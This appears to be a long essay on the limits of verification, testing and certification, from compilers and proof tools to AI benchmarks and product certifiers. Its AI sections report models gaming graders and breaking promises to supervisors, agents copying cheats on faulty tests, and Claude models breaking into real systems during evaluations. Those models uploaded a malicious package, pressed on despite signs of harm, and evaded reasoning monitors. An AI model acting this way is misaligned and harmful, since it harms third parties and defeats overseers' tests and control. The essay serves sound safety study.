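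### A compiler and a compression program

Compilers allow a fairer comparison, because one can give the same test programs to verified and unverified compilers. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, built Csmith, which writes random C programs that each have only one correct result. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the compiled versions and compared the outputs. If one output differed from the rest, the compiler that produced that version probably had a bug. Over three years they reported more than 325 bugs to the developers of 11 compilers. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others.

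CompCert, Leroy's verified compiler, has had bugs that its proof did not rule out. One version compiled the comparison −1 ≤ (1 && x) to code that returned false, although the right-hand side is always 0 or 1 and the comparison is therefore true. This bug and five like it were in the unverified front end, which first processes the C source. Two more bugs came from CompCert's model of the PowerPC processor, which omitted the size limit on a 16-bit instruction field. CompCert put −44,432 in that field, where the lowest possible value is −32,768. The assembler, which turns CompCert's output into machine code, caught the error.

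CompCert's main developer then extended the proof to more of the front end. Yang and colleagues spent about six CPU-years testing CompCert and found no wrong-code bugs in the version under development in early 2011. The same method found bugs in the middle end, where most optimization happens, in every other compiler they tested. It found none in CompCert's middle end, which has a proof. This contrast is probably the best evidence that verification works.

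*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a similar test from April 2026. Ten AI agents had written lean-zip, a version of the zlib compression library, in Lean and proved it correct. One of the main theorems states that compressing any data under one gigabyte and then decompressing it gives back the original. A programmer removed the theorems and documentation to hide that the code was verified, then told a Claude agent to attack it. The agent ran 16 fuzzers, which feed a program large numbers of altered inputs, for about 19 hours. In almost 106 million runs, it found no memory faults in the code that Lean had generated from lean-zip.

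It did find two bugs elsewhere. The first was in the ZIP archive parser, which nobody had verified. The parser accepted whatever size a file listed for its contents, so a 156-byte file listing several exabytes made the program run out of memory and crash.

The second was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that every Lean program uses for jobs such as reserving memory. To store n bytes, the runtime reserved n + 24. On a 64-bit machine, sizes start again from zero after 2^64 − 1. When a file's stated size was 2^64 − 1 bytes, the sum wrapped around to 23, so the runtime reserved only 23 bytes and the program could write far past the end of them. Every version of Lean 4 up to then had this fault.

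The compression theorem is still true, but it covers only data that lean-zip itself has compressed, and an attacker can send other data. Fuzzing is good at finding crashes and memory faults but would probably not reveal that a specification was too weak.

*The strengths and limits of formal verification* (Bhargavan, 2026) describes nine years of HACL*, a cryptographic library that Bhargavan helped build. Firefox and Linux use parts of it. The library has 135,000 lines generated from verified code and 1,800 lines of unverified connecting code. People found errors in its specifications twice, and found bugs in the connecting code more often.

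### The translation from Rust to F*

For newer algorithms, Bhargavan's company Cryspen writes ordinary Rust code and uses a tool called hax to translate it into F*, a language for writing proofs. The proof is about the F* version, but users run the Rust version. Bhargavan, Buyse and colleagues acknowledge in *hax* that they have no formal guarantee that the two versions match. They rely on tests that run both and compare the results.

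In *Verification Facade* (2026), Kobeissi looked for places where the versions differ and wrote five small cryptographic programs to exploit them. All five compile, pass functional tests and go through hax without a warning. Kobeissi's company, Symbolic Software, gives the details in a summary, *The Verification Facade* (2026).

| Program | Gap between the Rust code and the F* model | Consequence |
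|---|---|---|
| Ed25519 (signatures) | The Rust compiler ignores an assumption written in the code, but F* treats it as an axiom. | The code sets a bit that it should clear. A false assumption that the bit is clear then lets F* prove anything about the rest of the function. |
| ML-KEM (key exchange), arithmetic | In the model, a number that grows too large stops the program. In a release build it wraps around. | The proof leaves out the case of a silent wrong answer. |
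| ML-DSA (signatures) | F* needs a number that falls with each pass through a loop. If the programmer gives none, hax supplies a constant 0. | F* can prove nothing about a loop that protects the secret key. |
| ML-KEM, random sampling | The same constant 0, and an early exit that hax translates into an undefined operation. | F* can't prove that the sampled numbers are in range. |
| ChaCha20 (encryption) | The model doesn't define what rotating a number's bits does. | F* can't tell a rotation by 16 places from one by 15. |

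F* fully accepted the Ed25519, ChaCha20 and ML-KEM arithmetic programs. The two programs with loops failed the full check, which Symbolic Software attributes to an unrelated limitation of the solver. Symbolic Software adds that projects using hax commonly configure F* to accept modules with such loops without checking them.

Two later changes to hax are relevant to the paper, though Cryspen's posts about hax don't discuss it or say whether it prompted them. Cryspen's *This Month in Hax* (2026) reports that the May work included a concrete definition of rotation. Cryspen's *hax 0.4* (2026) announced a new way to translate code into Lean using Aeneas, the translator that Ho and colleagues used for SymCrypt. Kobeissi had pointed to Aeneas's approach as the way to close two further gaps, in how hax handles references and clean-up code. Translation into F* still uses the original engine.

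The five gaps aren't equally dangerous. The constant 0 requires a proof that 0 is less than 0, so an honest proof attempt gets stuck. The harm comes from accepting the module without the check. A tutorial that Cryspen published before the paper shows a user running into this problem and supplying a better number. The rotation gap matters if the proof only establishes that the program doesn't crash. But if the specification uses the same undefined rotation with the right rotation amounts, F* can't prove that a program with the wrong amounts matches it.

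The Ed25519 case is worse, because the result looks like a finished proof. Comparing the outputs of the two versions wouldn't expose the problem either, since both compute the same wrong bit. But the false assumption has to be written in the source, and a reviewer can search the source for assumptions just as a Lean user lists axioms. The arithmetic gap can arise without anyone writing a false statement. The developer can close it by proving that no number grows too large, or by leaving overflow checks on in the released program.

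Kobeissi built these programs as demonstrations, and they are not faults in a deployed library. Bhargavan had already written two months earlier that users must review and test hax, F* and the Rust compiler, as well as any unverified code. The paper adds specific things to look for.

### Neural networks and rounded arithmetic

Translation causes a different problem for neural networks. Changes to a picture that are too small for a person to notice can make a network give it a different label. A robustness verifier tries to prove that the network gives the same label to every picture within some small distance of a given one. The proof usually treats the network as a function on real numbers, but computers run it in floating-point arithmetic, which rounds after each step.

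Suppose the last step of a network adds 16,777,216, 1 and −16,777,216, and the network answers "stop sign" if the total is above 0.5. The exact total is 1. Single-precision numbers hold 24 binary digits, and 16,777,217 needs 25. A computer that adds from left to right therefore rounds the first sum back to 16,777,216, gets a total of 0 and doesn't answer "stop sign". If it adds the two large numbers first, it gets 1. The order matters in practice because hardware that does many additions at once may not always combine them in the same order.

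Real networks seldom contain such an extreme sum, but they make millions of small rounding errors. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed how to exploit these errors in networks trained to recognize digits and small photographs. They dimmed a picture until the verifier could only just prove it robust, then used the verifier to find the permitted alteration that came closest to changing the label. They made tiny random changes to the altered picture until the running network mislabelled it. The final picture was still within the distance for which the verifier had "proved" that the label could not change. PyTorch, a common toolkit for neural networks, offers several ways to compute the same layer. Each makes different rounding errors, so each needs its own pictures to exploit them.

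These pictures are at the limit of what the verifier could prove. A developer who trusts the network could require a safety margin, provided somebody has shown that the margin exceeds any possible rounding error. Jia and Rinard warn that adjusting the verifier's settings by guesswork gives no guarantee.

A margin doesn't help against somebody who designed the network to deceive. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, built networks that detect how a computer is running them, for example from the precision or the order of the additions. The sum above could be a simple detector, because it gives 0 in single precision and 1 in double precision. A network could behave normally when the total is 1 and swap its labels when it is 0. A verifier based on exact arithmetic would check only the normal behaviour. All the verifiers that Szász and colleagues tested were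 vulnerable, including ones designed to bound the exact result correctly despite their own rounding.

This differs from a 2021 attack by Zombori and colleagues, which, according to Szász and colleagues, exploited numerical errors in the verifier's own solver. More careful arithmetic in the verifier would fix those errors but not the mismatch with the running network, because the verifier would still be analyzing a different function from the one the network computes when it runs.

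One solution is to run the network in whole-number or fixed-point arithmetic, where rounding is absent or easy to bound. Otherwise, the verifier has to cover every order of operations that the machine might use. Szász and colleagues knew of no verifier that did this soundly when the order varies at random, and they argue that such a verifier would need much more computation.

### Testing the specification of a processor

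Proofs about machine code rely on a specification of the processor. In *How can you trust formally verified software?*, a talk about his work at the chip designer ARM, Reid says that one such specification has about 43,000 lines and another, for simpler processors, has about 15,000. He concludes that they are too large to be "obviously correct", so ARM checks them in several ways.

ARM can execute its specifications like programs, so engineers tested them with its existing suite of 11,000 test programs, about two billion instructions in total. They also translated a specification into the language of chip designs and used a program called a model checker to search for cases where the specification and an actual design differed. A difference can reveal a bug in either the specification or the design.

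These methods miss errors that the specification and the design share. Reid therefore also wrote rules that the specification should obey and tried to prove them. For example, a processor that has locked up after a serious fault should not fetch more instructions, and only a few events, such as a reset, should get it out of that state. By the time of the talk, this had exposed 12 bugs in the specification. Somebody has to think of each rule first, as with the tests for definitions in mathematics.

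The model checker compares a design with the specification. It can't show that a factory made a particular chip correctly, or that the chip will work correctly when it is too hot or under a row-hammer attack. For that, users have to rely on tests of the finished chip under conditions like those it will face.

### Compiling the compiler twice

A verified compiler such as CompCert removes most of the risk of accidental mistranslation. Proofs that cover the compiled binary, like those for seL4 on some processors and Kaashoek and Zeldovich's 2026 proof for xv6, remove the need to trust the compiler. A correct compiler can still break a property that its theorem doesn't cover. Bhargavan notes that programmers write cryptographic code so that its running time doesn't depend on the secret key, and that optimizing compilers sometimes undo this. The program still computes the right answer, but an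 attacker who measures its running time may learn the key.

Sabotage needs a different defence. In Thompson's attack, a compiler's binary contains code that doesn't appear in its source. In 2005 David A. Wheeler described diverse double-compiling, a way to detect this. Suppose programmers have the source of compiler A, a binary of A that they don't trust, and an unrelated compiler, B.

1. They compile A's source with B and call the result A1. Its machine code will differ from the suspect binary, because B translates in its own way, but it should behave as A's source prescribes.
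2. They compile A's source again, this time with A1, and call the result A2.
3. They compare A2 with the suspect binary, bit by bit.

If the suspect binary faithfully implements A's source and somebody built it by compiling that source with A itself, it should be identical to A2, because both come from compiling A's source with a compiler that follows that source. If the suspect binary contains Thompson's additions, A2 will lack them and the two binaries will differ.

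B can be a poor compiler, or even a sabotaged one, as long as it compiles A's source correctly and doesn't contain a matching attack on A. That is much more plausible for an old or obscure compiler from another developer. The method also requires A to always produce the same output from the same source, so a compiler that writes the date into its binaries would fail the comparison even if nobody had tampered with it. A match shows that the binary corresponds to the source, but somebody still has to check the source for sabotage.

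### Which model is running?

Someone who uses an AI model over the internet can't check its binary, so the company may be serving a different version from the one an evaluator tested. Hardware attestation is meant to show which version is running. The chip maker puts a secret signing key in each chip. When the machine starts the model, the chip computes a hash of the software and the model's weights, the numbers that training produced. It signs this hash together with a fresh random number from the user, so that nobody can reuse an old signature. The user checks the signature against the chip maker's certificate and compares the hash with that of the tested version.

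The hash has to cover more than the weights. A company could serve the same weights with different hidden instructions or without the filter used in the test. The networks that Szász and colleagues built would behave differently at another numerical precision even with the same weights, so the hash should also cover the software that does the arithmetic and its settings. Even then, a match only shows that the running system is the one that was tested, and the evidence that it is safe has to come from the tests.

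Researchers have also extracted attestation keys from such hardware, as in the TEE.fail attack of 2025, so users still have to trust the chip makers and anyone with physical access to the machines.

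## When the checker is a set of tests

Most claims about AI systems rest on tests. Nobody has written a precise specification of a helpful answer, so nobody can formally prove that a chatbot's answers are helpful. A test suite is only a partial specification, because each test specifies what the system should do with one input. If the only test of a sorting program is the list 3, 1, 2, a program that always returns 1, 2, 3 will pass. A thousand more tests would catch that program, but they would not catch a program that stores the expected answer to every test.

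A pass therefore directly shows only that the system did well on the inputs tested. Concluding more requires a reason to think it would also do well on other inputs. Testers have such a reason if they draw the inputs at random from the system's real use, because they can then estimate how often it fails there.

### What a clean run supports

If a system fails on a share p of its inputs, the chance that it passes all n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers who see no failures can set an upper bound on p at the value that makes this chance 5%, the conventional threshold. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, or about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the bound is about 3/n. After 3,000 trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is therefore about one in 1,000.

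*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this rule to surgeons for n above 30. A surgeon who has seen no case of a complication in 100 operations can't rule out a risk of 3%. The true risk may be far lower, but the clean record doesn't show that. One failure in n trials raises the bound to about 4.7/n.

The table shows how many clean trials different bounds require. The times are for an AI agent that takes ten minutes per task and does one task at a time.

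| Clean trials | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Testing time |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 2 days |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 3 weeks |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | 57 years |
| 3 billion | 1 in a billion | 57,000 years |

With a thousand copies running at once, testers could reach a bound of one failure in a million in three weeks, but one in a billion would take 57 years, and somebody would have to judge three billion results. Whether a bound is good enough depends on how much people use the system. At one failure in 1,000, a service that handles ten million requests daily fails 10,000 times.

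Aviation engineers ran into this problem decades ago, because some aircraft equipment must fail less than once in a billion hours. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper by the NASA engineers Butler and Finelli, considers a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Such a system runs for an average of about ten billion hours before it fails. Testing one copy until its first failure would take about 1.14 million years, and testing 10,000 copies at once would take about 114 years.

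They also checked whether testers could save time by extrapolating from how the failure rate falls as programmers fix bugs. In one program from an earlier experiment, the rate fell from 98% of inputs after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one alone would take about 340,000 years.

In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) examined testing, extrapolation, redundancy and good engineering practice. They concluded that even combining these often fell several orders of magnitude short of what some real systems needed.

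The limit varies from system to system. Butler and Finelli calculated that about 16 months of testing could show that a system meets the aviation target if it receives only one input a day but testers can run it ten times a second. In a later article, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini objected to being cited for a fixed limit such as one in 10,000. They noted that cheap computing now allowed far more simulated testing. But this made other doubts more important, such as whether one can trust the test harness, which runs the trials, and the oracle, which decides whether each result is correct.

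### Trials that don't match real use

The 3/n rule assumes that the trials are independent. Asking a model 30 questions 100 times each produces 3,000 results but reveals little about how it would answer a 31st. The rule also assumes that every trial tests the same system, so developers who fix a failure and keep counting are adding up results from two different programs.

Asking each question only once has the opposite problem, because it can miss intermittent failures. A model with a 90% chance of answering any question correctly on each try will score about 90% when asked once, but it will get only about 35% of the questions right ten times in a row. A business that needs the same job done correctly every day should care more about the lower figure.

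Passing random trials drawn from ordinary use is also weak evidence of safety against attackers, who choose their inputs. If one phrasing in a million gets a model to give dangerous instructions, 3,000 random trials will almost certainly miss it. An attacker only has to find it once and can then share it.

### Coding tests that mark good work wrong

Even with well-chosen inputs, the oracle can be wrong. SWE-bench is a set of real problems from open-source Python projects. A model receives a description of the problem and the project's code, and passes if its fix satisfies hidden tests that came with the programmers' own fix. In 2024 OpenAI had three experts review each of 1,699 problems and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified.

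OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second audit, of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious faults in the tests or the description of 59.4% of the problems. In 35.5%, the tests required implementation details that the description did not specify. One set of tests, for example, imported a function called "get_annotation", so correct fixes without a function of that name failed. In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description did not mention. One task described a single bug, but its tests covered three.

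OpenAI chose these 138 problems because a model had trouble with them, so the share of faulty problems is probably lower in the full set. But even if the other 362 are all sound, about one in six of the 500 is faulty, even though three experts had approved each problem.

OpenAI also found that models had been trained on some of the answers. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce original fixes almost word for word. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the auditors considered nearly impossible. One of them required a parameter that wasn't in the description, and the model recalled in its written reasoning which version of the software had introduced it. A score obtained this way is weak evidence of how well a model can fix new bugs, because nobody has published their fixes.

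OpenAI advised other developers to use a newer set, SWE-bench Pro, and then audited that too. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken and withdraws the advice. Some tests were too strict, and others were so lax that incomplete fixes passed. The best score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that scores 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken ones, presumably through lax tests, lucky guesses or remembered answers.

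Tests can also check what they cover correctly and still miss things that users need. In a comparison published in March 2026, four maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 changes written by AI models dating from mid-2024 to late 2025. They weren't told whether a person or a model had written each change. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests. Some were badly written, some broke other code, and some didn't solve the problem.

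This estimate allows for the maintainers' inconsistency, since they accepted only 68% of a sample of human-written fixes that the projects had adopted. The test score overstated how much of the models' work was ready to use. The models had one attempt and no feedback, so they might have satisfied the maintainers with feedback or more attempts.

The maintainers also looked at some changes that had failed the tests for 27 problems, and found a valid fix for only one of the problems. OpenAI had picked problems on which a model kept failing, where overly strict tests would be concentrated, so its audit does not necessarily conflict with this result.

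### Models that aim at the grader

A faulty test does more harm if the system can learn to exploit it. In reinforcement learning, a grader scores a model's outputs and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The model may learn to do what its developers want, or whatever it predicts the grader will reward. These two kinds of model behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers want, so no number of trials under that condition can tell them apart.

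In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separated them by training two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. Both copies then faced a task they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor.

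The experiment used versions of o3 saved at different points in its training. With a late version, the copy that had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task broke its promise 87% of the time, while the other copy broke it 9% of the time. With an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. So as training went on, the model's honesty depended more on what it had learned the grader rewards.

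The training run had no safety training, so these figures don't describe a product that OpenAI released. The documents also seem to have changed more than beliefs about the grader. Both sets made the earlier version break fewer promises, and Højmark and colleagues suspect this is because the documents mentioned honesty so often. But both sets mentioned honesty, so this doesn't explain the gap between the two copies.

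The experiment used documents because a capable model may recognize a preference stated in its instructions as a test. In one transcript, GPT-5.5 took the grader's stated preference for a trap and, apparently for that reason, wrote the code that the user wanted. A model like this could pass every test of honesty and still be dishonest when it thinks nobody is grading it, so a 3/n bound from those tests wouldn't cover such situations.

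Evaluators usually test one agent at a time, which can also mislead. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave AI agents programming problems with one faulty test that correct code would fail. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass it. Working alone, 7% of agents did so anyway. Among agents who saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

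Catching cheats did not stop cheating from spreading. In one experiment an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the team's record still cheated. Warnings from honest agents worked better. In the networks, the cheating rate after three rounds was 12% with warnings and 30% without them.

Agents that read one another's work are therefore not independent trials, so a failure rate measured on single agents can be far too low for a team. It is less clear how often this happens in practice, because Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments and every task had a faulty test. The models also differed. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. By the 3/n rule, 84 clean cases are still consistent with a failure rate of up to about 3.6%.

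### A simulation that wasn't one

Tests also depend on assumptions about where they run. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organizations during tests of their hacking ability. In these tests, a model has to retrieve a secret piece of text from a target machine. The models were told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected.

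In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository from which people install most Python software. Fifteen systems installed it. The model then used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database.

Anthropic first said the models had attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of the simulation. In September it said it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based on what the models had written about them. When Anthropic reran parts of the Mythos 5 episode with stronger signs that the internet was real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but mostly continued, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes the incidents to recklessness and reasoning biased towards continuing the task.

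Anthropic's tests before release had given no warning of misbehaviour this serious. None of them had combined a task that had no permitted solution with mixed signs about whether the setting was real or simulated. In a test Anthropic has since built to combine the two, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in about 30%. The newer models did this only after stating that the setting was simulated. They were right, so it is hard to tell what they would do on the real internet. Anthropic says that building alignment tests that represent how a model behaves in deployment is an open research problem.

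In July, Anthropic used AI agents to search about 141,000 transcripts for incidents, but the agents missed a set of test runs that also had internet access. A fourth incident was found in those runs in August. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe.

### AI models as judges

People can't read that many transcripts or mark millions of answers, so developers often use one model to judge another. The judge adds less if it makes the same mistakes as the model it is judging. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had picked randomly among the three wrong options. In a comparison of 349 models, the rate was 42%, compared with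 13% for random picks.

Models from the same company or with the same basic design had more errors in common. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. The best available judge for a strong model may therefore share many of its errors.

A judge that shares a model's mistake marks it as correct. If a model gets 100 questions wrong and the judge would get 40 of them wrong too, the judge would approve about 13 of the errors if both chose at random among three wrong options. If they choose the same wrong answer on 60% of those 40 questions, the judge approves 24. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company. Judges underrated more accurate models, because a judge marks a right answer as wrong when its own answer differs.

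These results come from multiple-choice questions and models from 2025 or earlier. A judge with a narrower job can do much better, like the reviewer that caught 171 of 172 cheats. For broader jobs the evidence is mixed. In the audit of SWE-bench Pro, AI agents supervised by a researcher identified 200 broken tasks, while software engineers identified 249. The biggest difference was in spotting lax tests, which let bad work through.

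A judge can also err because it relies on the same evidence as the model. Anthropic found that some of its monitors, which read a model's reasoning after the event, would have missed the Mythos 5 attack because that reasoning led them to conclude that the environment was simulated. Monitors that block dangerous actions as they happen did catch this behaviour.

Engineers once hoped to make aircraft software extremely reliable by having separate teams write several versions and letting the versions vote. If two versions each failed independently once in 1,000 cases, they would fail together once in a million. Butler and Finelli objected that nobody could confirm this independence by testing, because that would take as long as testing for the tiny failure rate itself. The same objection applies to multiplying the error rates of two AI judges. For more ordinary error rates, people can measure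 how often errors overlap, and Kim and colleagues advise calibrating each pairing of judge and model on questions with known answers. Those answers can't come from another model with the same blind spots.

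## Judging a certifier

Someone buying a security chip or a breast implant can't check whether it is safe, because they usually lack the expertise and the manufacturer keeps the design and test results to itself. A certifier examines the product or its manufacturer and vouches for the product. The buyer has to trust that the certifier is competent, independent of the manufacturer and able to inspect what matters for safety.

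Other organizations vouch for the certifier. An accreditation body reviews the certifier's staff, procedures and some of its past work, and recognizes it as competent to certify. A government recognizes the accreditation body and decides which products need a certificate. The details vary by product. For security chips in Europe, an accredited laboratory examines the chip and a public body issues the certificate. For medical devices, EU member states appoint certifiers called notified bodies. Only the certifier or its laboratory examines the product, so an accreditation body can approve a certifier's procedures without examining any of the products it certifies.

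The certifier may not look at one either, because certificates can rest on different kinds of examination.

| What the certifier examines | What it can find | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| A sample, such as one reading from a chimney | A fault in that item or on that day | Faults elsewhere, or a plant that runs more cleanly during visits |
| A design file | A bad design | A factory that doesn't follow the design |
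| A management system: the company's procedures for buying, making and checking | Missing or neglected procedures | Forged records, or a bad design that everyone follows carefully |
| The product itself | Flaws in the version examined | Flaws that the examiner doesn't know how to look for |

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on what makes certifiers honest comes from a randomized experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator to change how auditors were chosen, paid and checked (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

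Since 1996 Gujarat had required highly polluting plants to submit a yearly audit. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year and measure pollution in the air and water. Auditors had to renew their licence every two years, could audit a plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose their licence for a false report. But auditors and plants said in interviews that a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees, or $200 to $300. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant, cost about 40,000. At those prices, many auditors can't have been taking all the required measurements.

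The experiment covered 473 plants and moved a random half of them to a new arrangement:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

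The other plants kept the old arrangement. Near the end of the second year, the engineers also repeated readings at some of these plants, without warning their auditors that this could happen.

These repeat visits showed how unreliable audits were under the old system. For particles in chimney smoke, the legal limit was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded it, but the engineers found that 59% did. The auditors reported 73% of plants as being between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% in the engineers' readings. Some plants were much cleaner than their auditors had reported, presumably because making up an unremarkable number was cheaper than taking a measurement. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed that a plant was within the limit.

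The new arrangement reduced such false reports by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both arrangements at once, and they were 18 percentage points less likely to report compliance under the new one, so better auditors can't explain the drop. Repeating one reading in five also makes regular cheating risky. If the checks are independent, an auditor who fakes ten readings has only an 11% chance (0.8¹⁰) that nobody repeats any of them. Some auditors still cheated. Under the new arrangement, 39% of the auditors' particle readings were just below the limit, compared with 14% of the engineers' readings.

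Pollution also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. Most of the fall was in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues' explanation is that honest reports changed what plants did mainly where the regulator was likely to act on them. When a plant exceeded a limit more than tenfold, the regulator threatened to close it or cut off its utilities in over 70% of cases, compared with under 10% when a plant was less than 50% over.

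The experiment tested the four changes together, so it can't show how much each one contributed. The pollution that auditors reported jumped when accuracy pay began, which is some separate evidence for that change, but this comparison wasn't randomized. Duflo and colleagues also argue that the changes depend on one another. Without repeat visits, for example, auditors could take the higher fee without reporting accurately. The experiment lasted only two years, and over a longer period the engineers might start colluding with the auditors. By a tentative estimate, the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of about $7,300.

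### An approved gel that the factory stopped using

The Gujarat auditors often didn't do the work they were paid for. A certifier can also carry out most of its prescribed checks and still miss a fraud, as TÜV Rheinland did with breast implants.

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French manufacturer, appointed TÜV, a German notified body, to assess its silicone implants. TÜV approved PIP's quality system in 1997 and renewed that approval three times. In March 2004 it approved the implant's design file, which specified a gel made by Nusil. But PIP had been filling many of its implants with a different, industrial silicone since October 2002. French health inspectors discovered this on a two-day visit in March 2010. Health authorities advised women to have the implants removed because they were at risk of rupturing early and the gel could cause inflammation. A court later convicted PIP's managers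 of fraud.

Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient who had her implants removed, sued TÜV for €40,000. She argued that TÜV would have discovered the fraud if it had looked at PIP's invoices and delivery notes. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case C-219/15 Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (2017) held that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced inspections, examine the devices or read the manufacturer's business records. The body had to take all necessary steps only once there was evidence that a device might not comply.

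The evidence was in business records that TÜV had no general duty to read. The Cour de cassation, France's highest civil court, addressed this difficulty in *Pourvoi n° 21-14.843* (2023). TÜV's auditors had acknowledged checking PIP's purchasing department. PIP bought no Nusil gel in 2004 but made about 20,000 of the implants that year. The court called this mismatch an obvious anomaly that justified an unannounced visit.

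TÜV replied that a lack of orders in one period proved nothing. It said that PIP bought many other materials, including other Nusil products, and might have been using up old stock, so an auditor would have had to reconcile purchases, stocks and production at every visit. TÜV also argued that PIP's implants had ruptured about as often as other makers' until late 2009. The argument about stock is reasonable for a few slow months, but much weaker for a whole year without orders after two years of sharply lower purchases.

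The Cour de cassation partly overturned the lower court's judgment, which had blamed TÜV for certificates from April 2001, before the fraud began. But it confirmed that TÜV had failed in its duties of control and vigilance, as Le Quotidien du Médecin reported. The weak link was between the design file and the factory, since TÜV had approved a file describing one implant while PIP was selling another.

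### Boeing employees acting for the regulator

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, certified the first Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. Two of the aircraft crashed within five months of each other, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people.

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which made it handle differently in some situations. Boeing added software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated it was too high. MCAS relied on a single sensor, so if that sensor failed, the software could push the nose down repeatedly while the pilots struggled to raise it. The danger came from the rule itself, so a proof that the code followed the rule would probably have succeeded. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), by the Democratic staff of the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, found that MCAS also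 failed to meet its own design requirements. Checking MCAS against those requirements might therefore have exposed the problem even if checking the code against the rule had not.

The FAA had delegated much of the certification to Boeing employees known as authorized representatives, who had the expertise and access that outside certifiers often lack. According to Business Jet Traveler, one of them raised concerns inside Boeing in 2016, including about MCAS activating repeatedly, but didn't pass them to the FAA. Boeing didn't change the design enough to resolve the concerns.

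The FAA also relied on Boeing to tell it what needed attention. Boeing did not classify MCAS as critical to safety, and the committee concluded, in a report quoted by Good Morning America, that Boeing had played down the system to avoid closer scrutiny and extra pilot training. Claims Journal's *Boeing, FAA Failures To Blame For 737 Max Crashes* (2020) adds that Boeing concealed MCAS from the pilots. Yet federal guidelines assumed that pilots would respond to a failure of such a system within four seconds. The committee describes a ten-second test scenario that a Boeing test pilot called catastrophic.

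The certifiers knew enough, but they worked for Boeing, whose aircraft they were certifying, and what they knew didn't reach the FAA. Boeing and the FAA have suggested that the certification followed the FAA's rules. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure took this as a sign that the rules needed repair. The FAA later required MCAS to use data from two sensors.

### Eighty evaluations of the same flaw

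Infineon is one of the largest makers of secure elements, small chips that store secret keys in passports, payment cards and hardware login tokens. An attacker who steals such a device should not be able to extract its key. Secure elements go through the strictest evaluations under Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying product security.

*EUCLEAK* (Roche, 2024) showed that an attacker could extract secret keys from Infineon's chips. To sign a message, the chip picks a new secret number and computes its inverse, and the time this took depended on the number. Infineon multiplied the number by a random value to hide it, but the random value was too short. Roche opened a YubiKey, a popular login token, and held an electromagnetic probe over the chip for a few minutes while it signed messages. About a day of computing then gave him the secret key, which would let an attacker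 make a working copy of the token.

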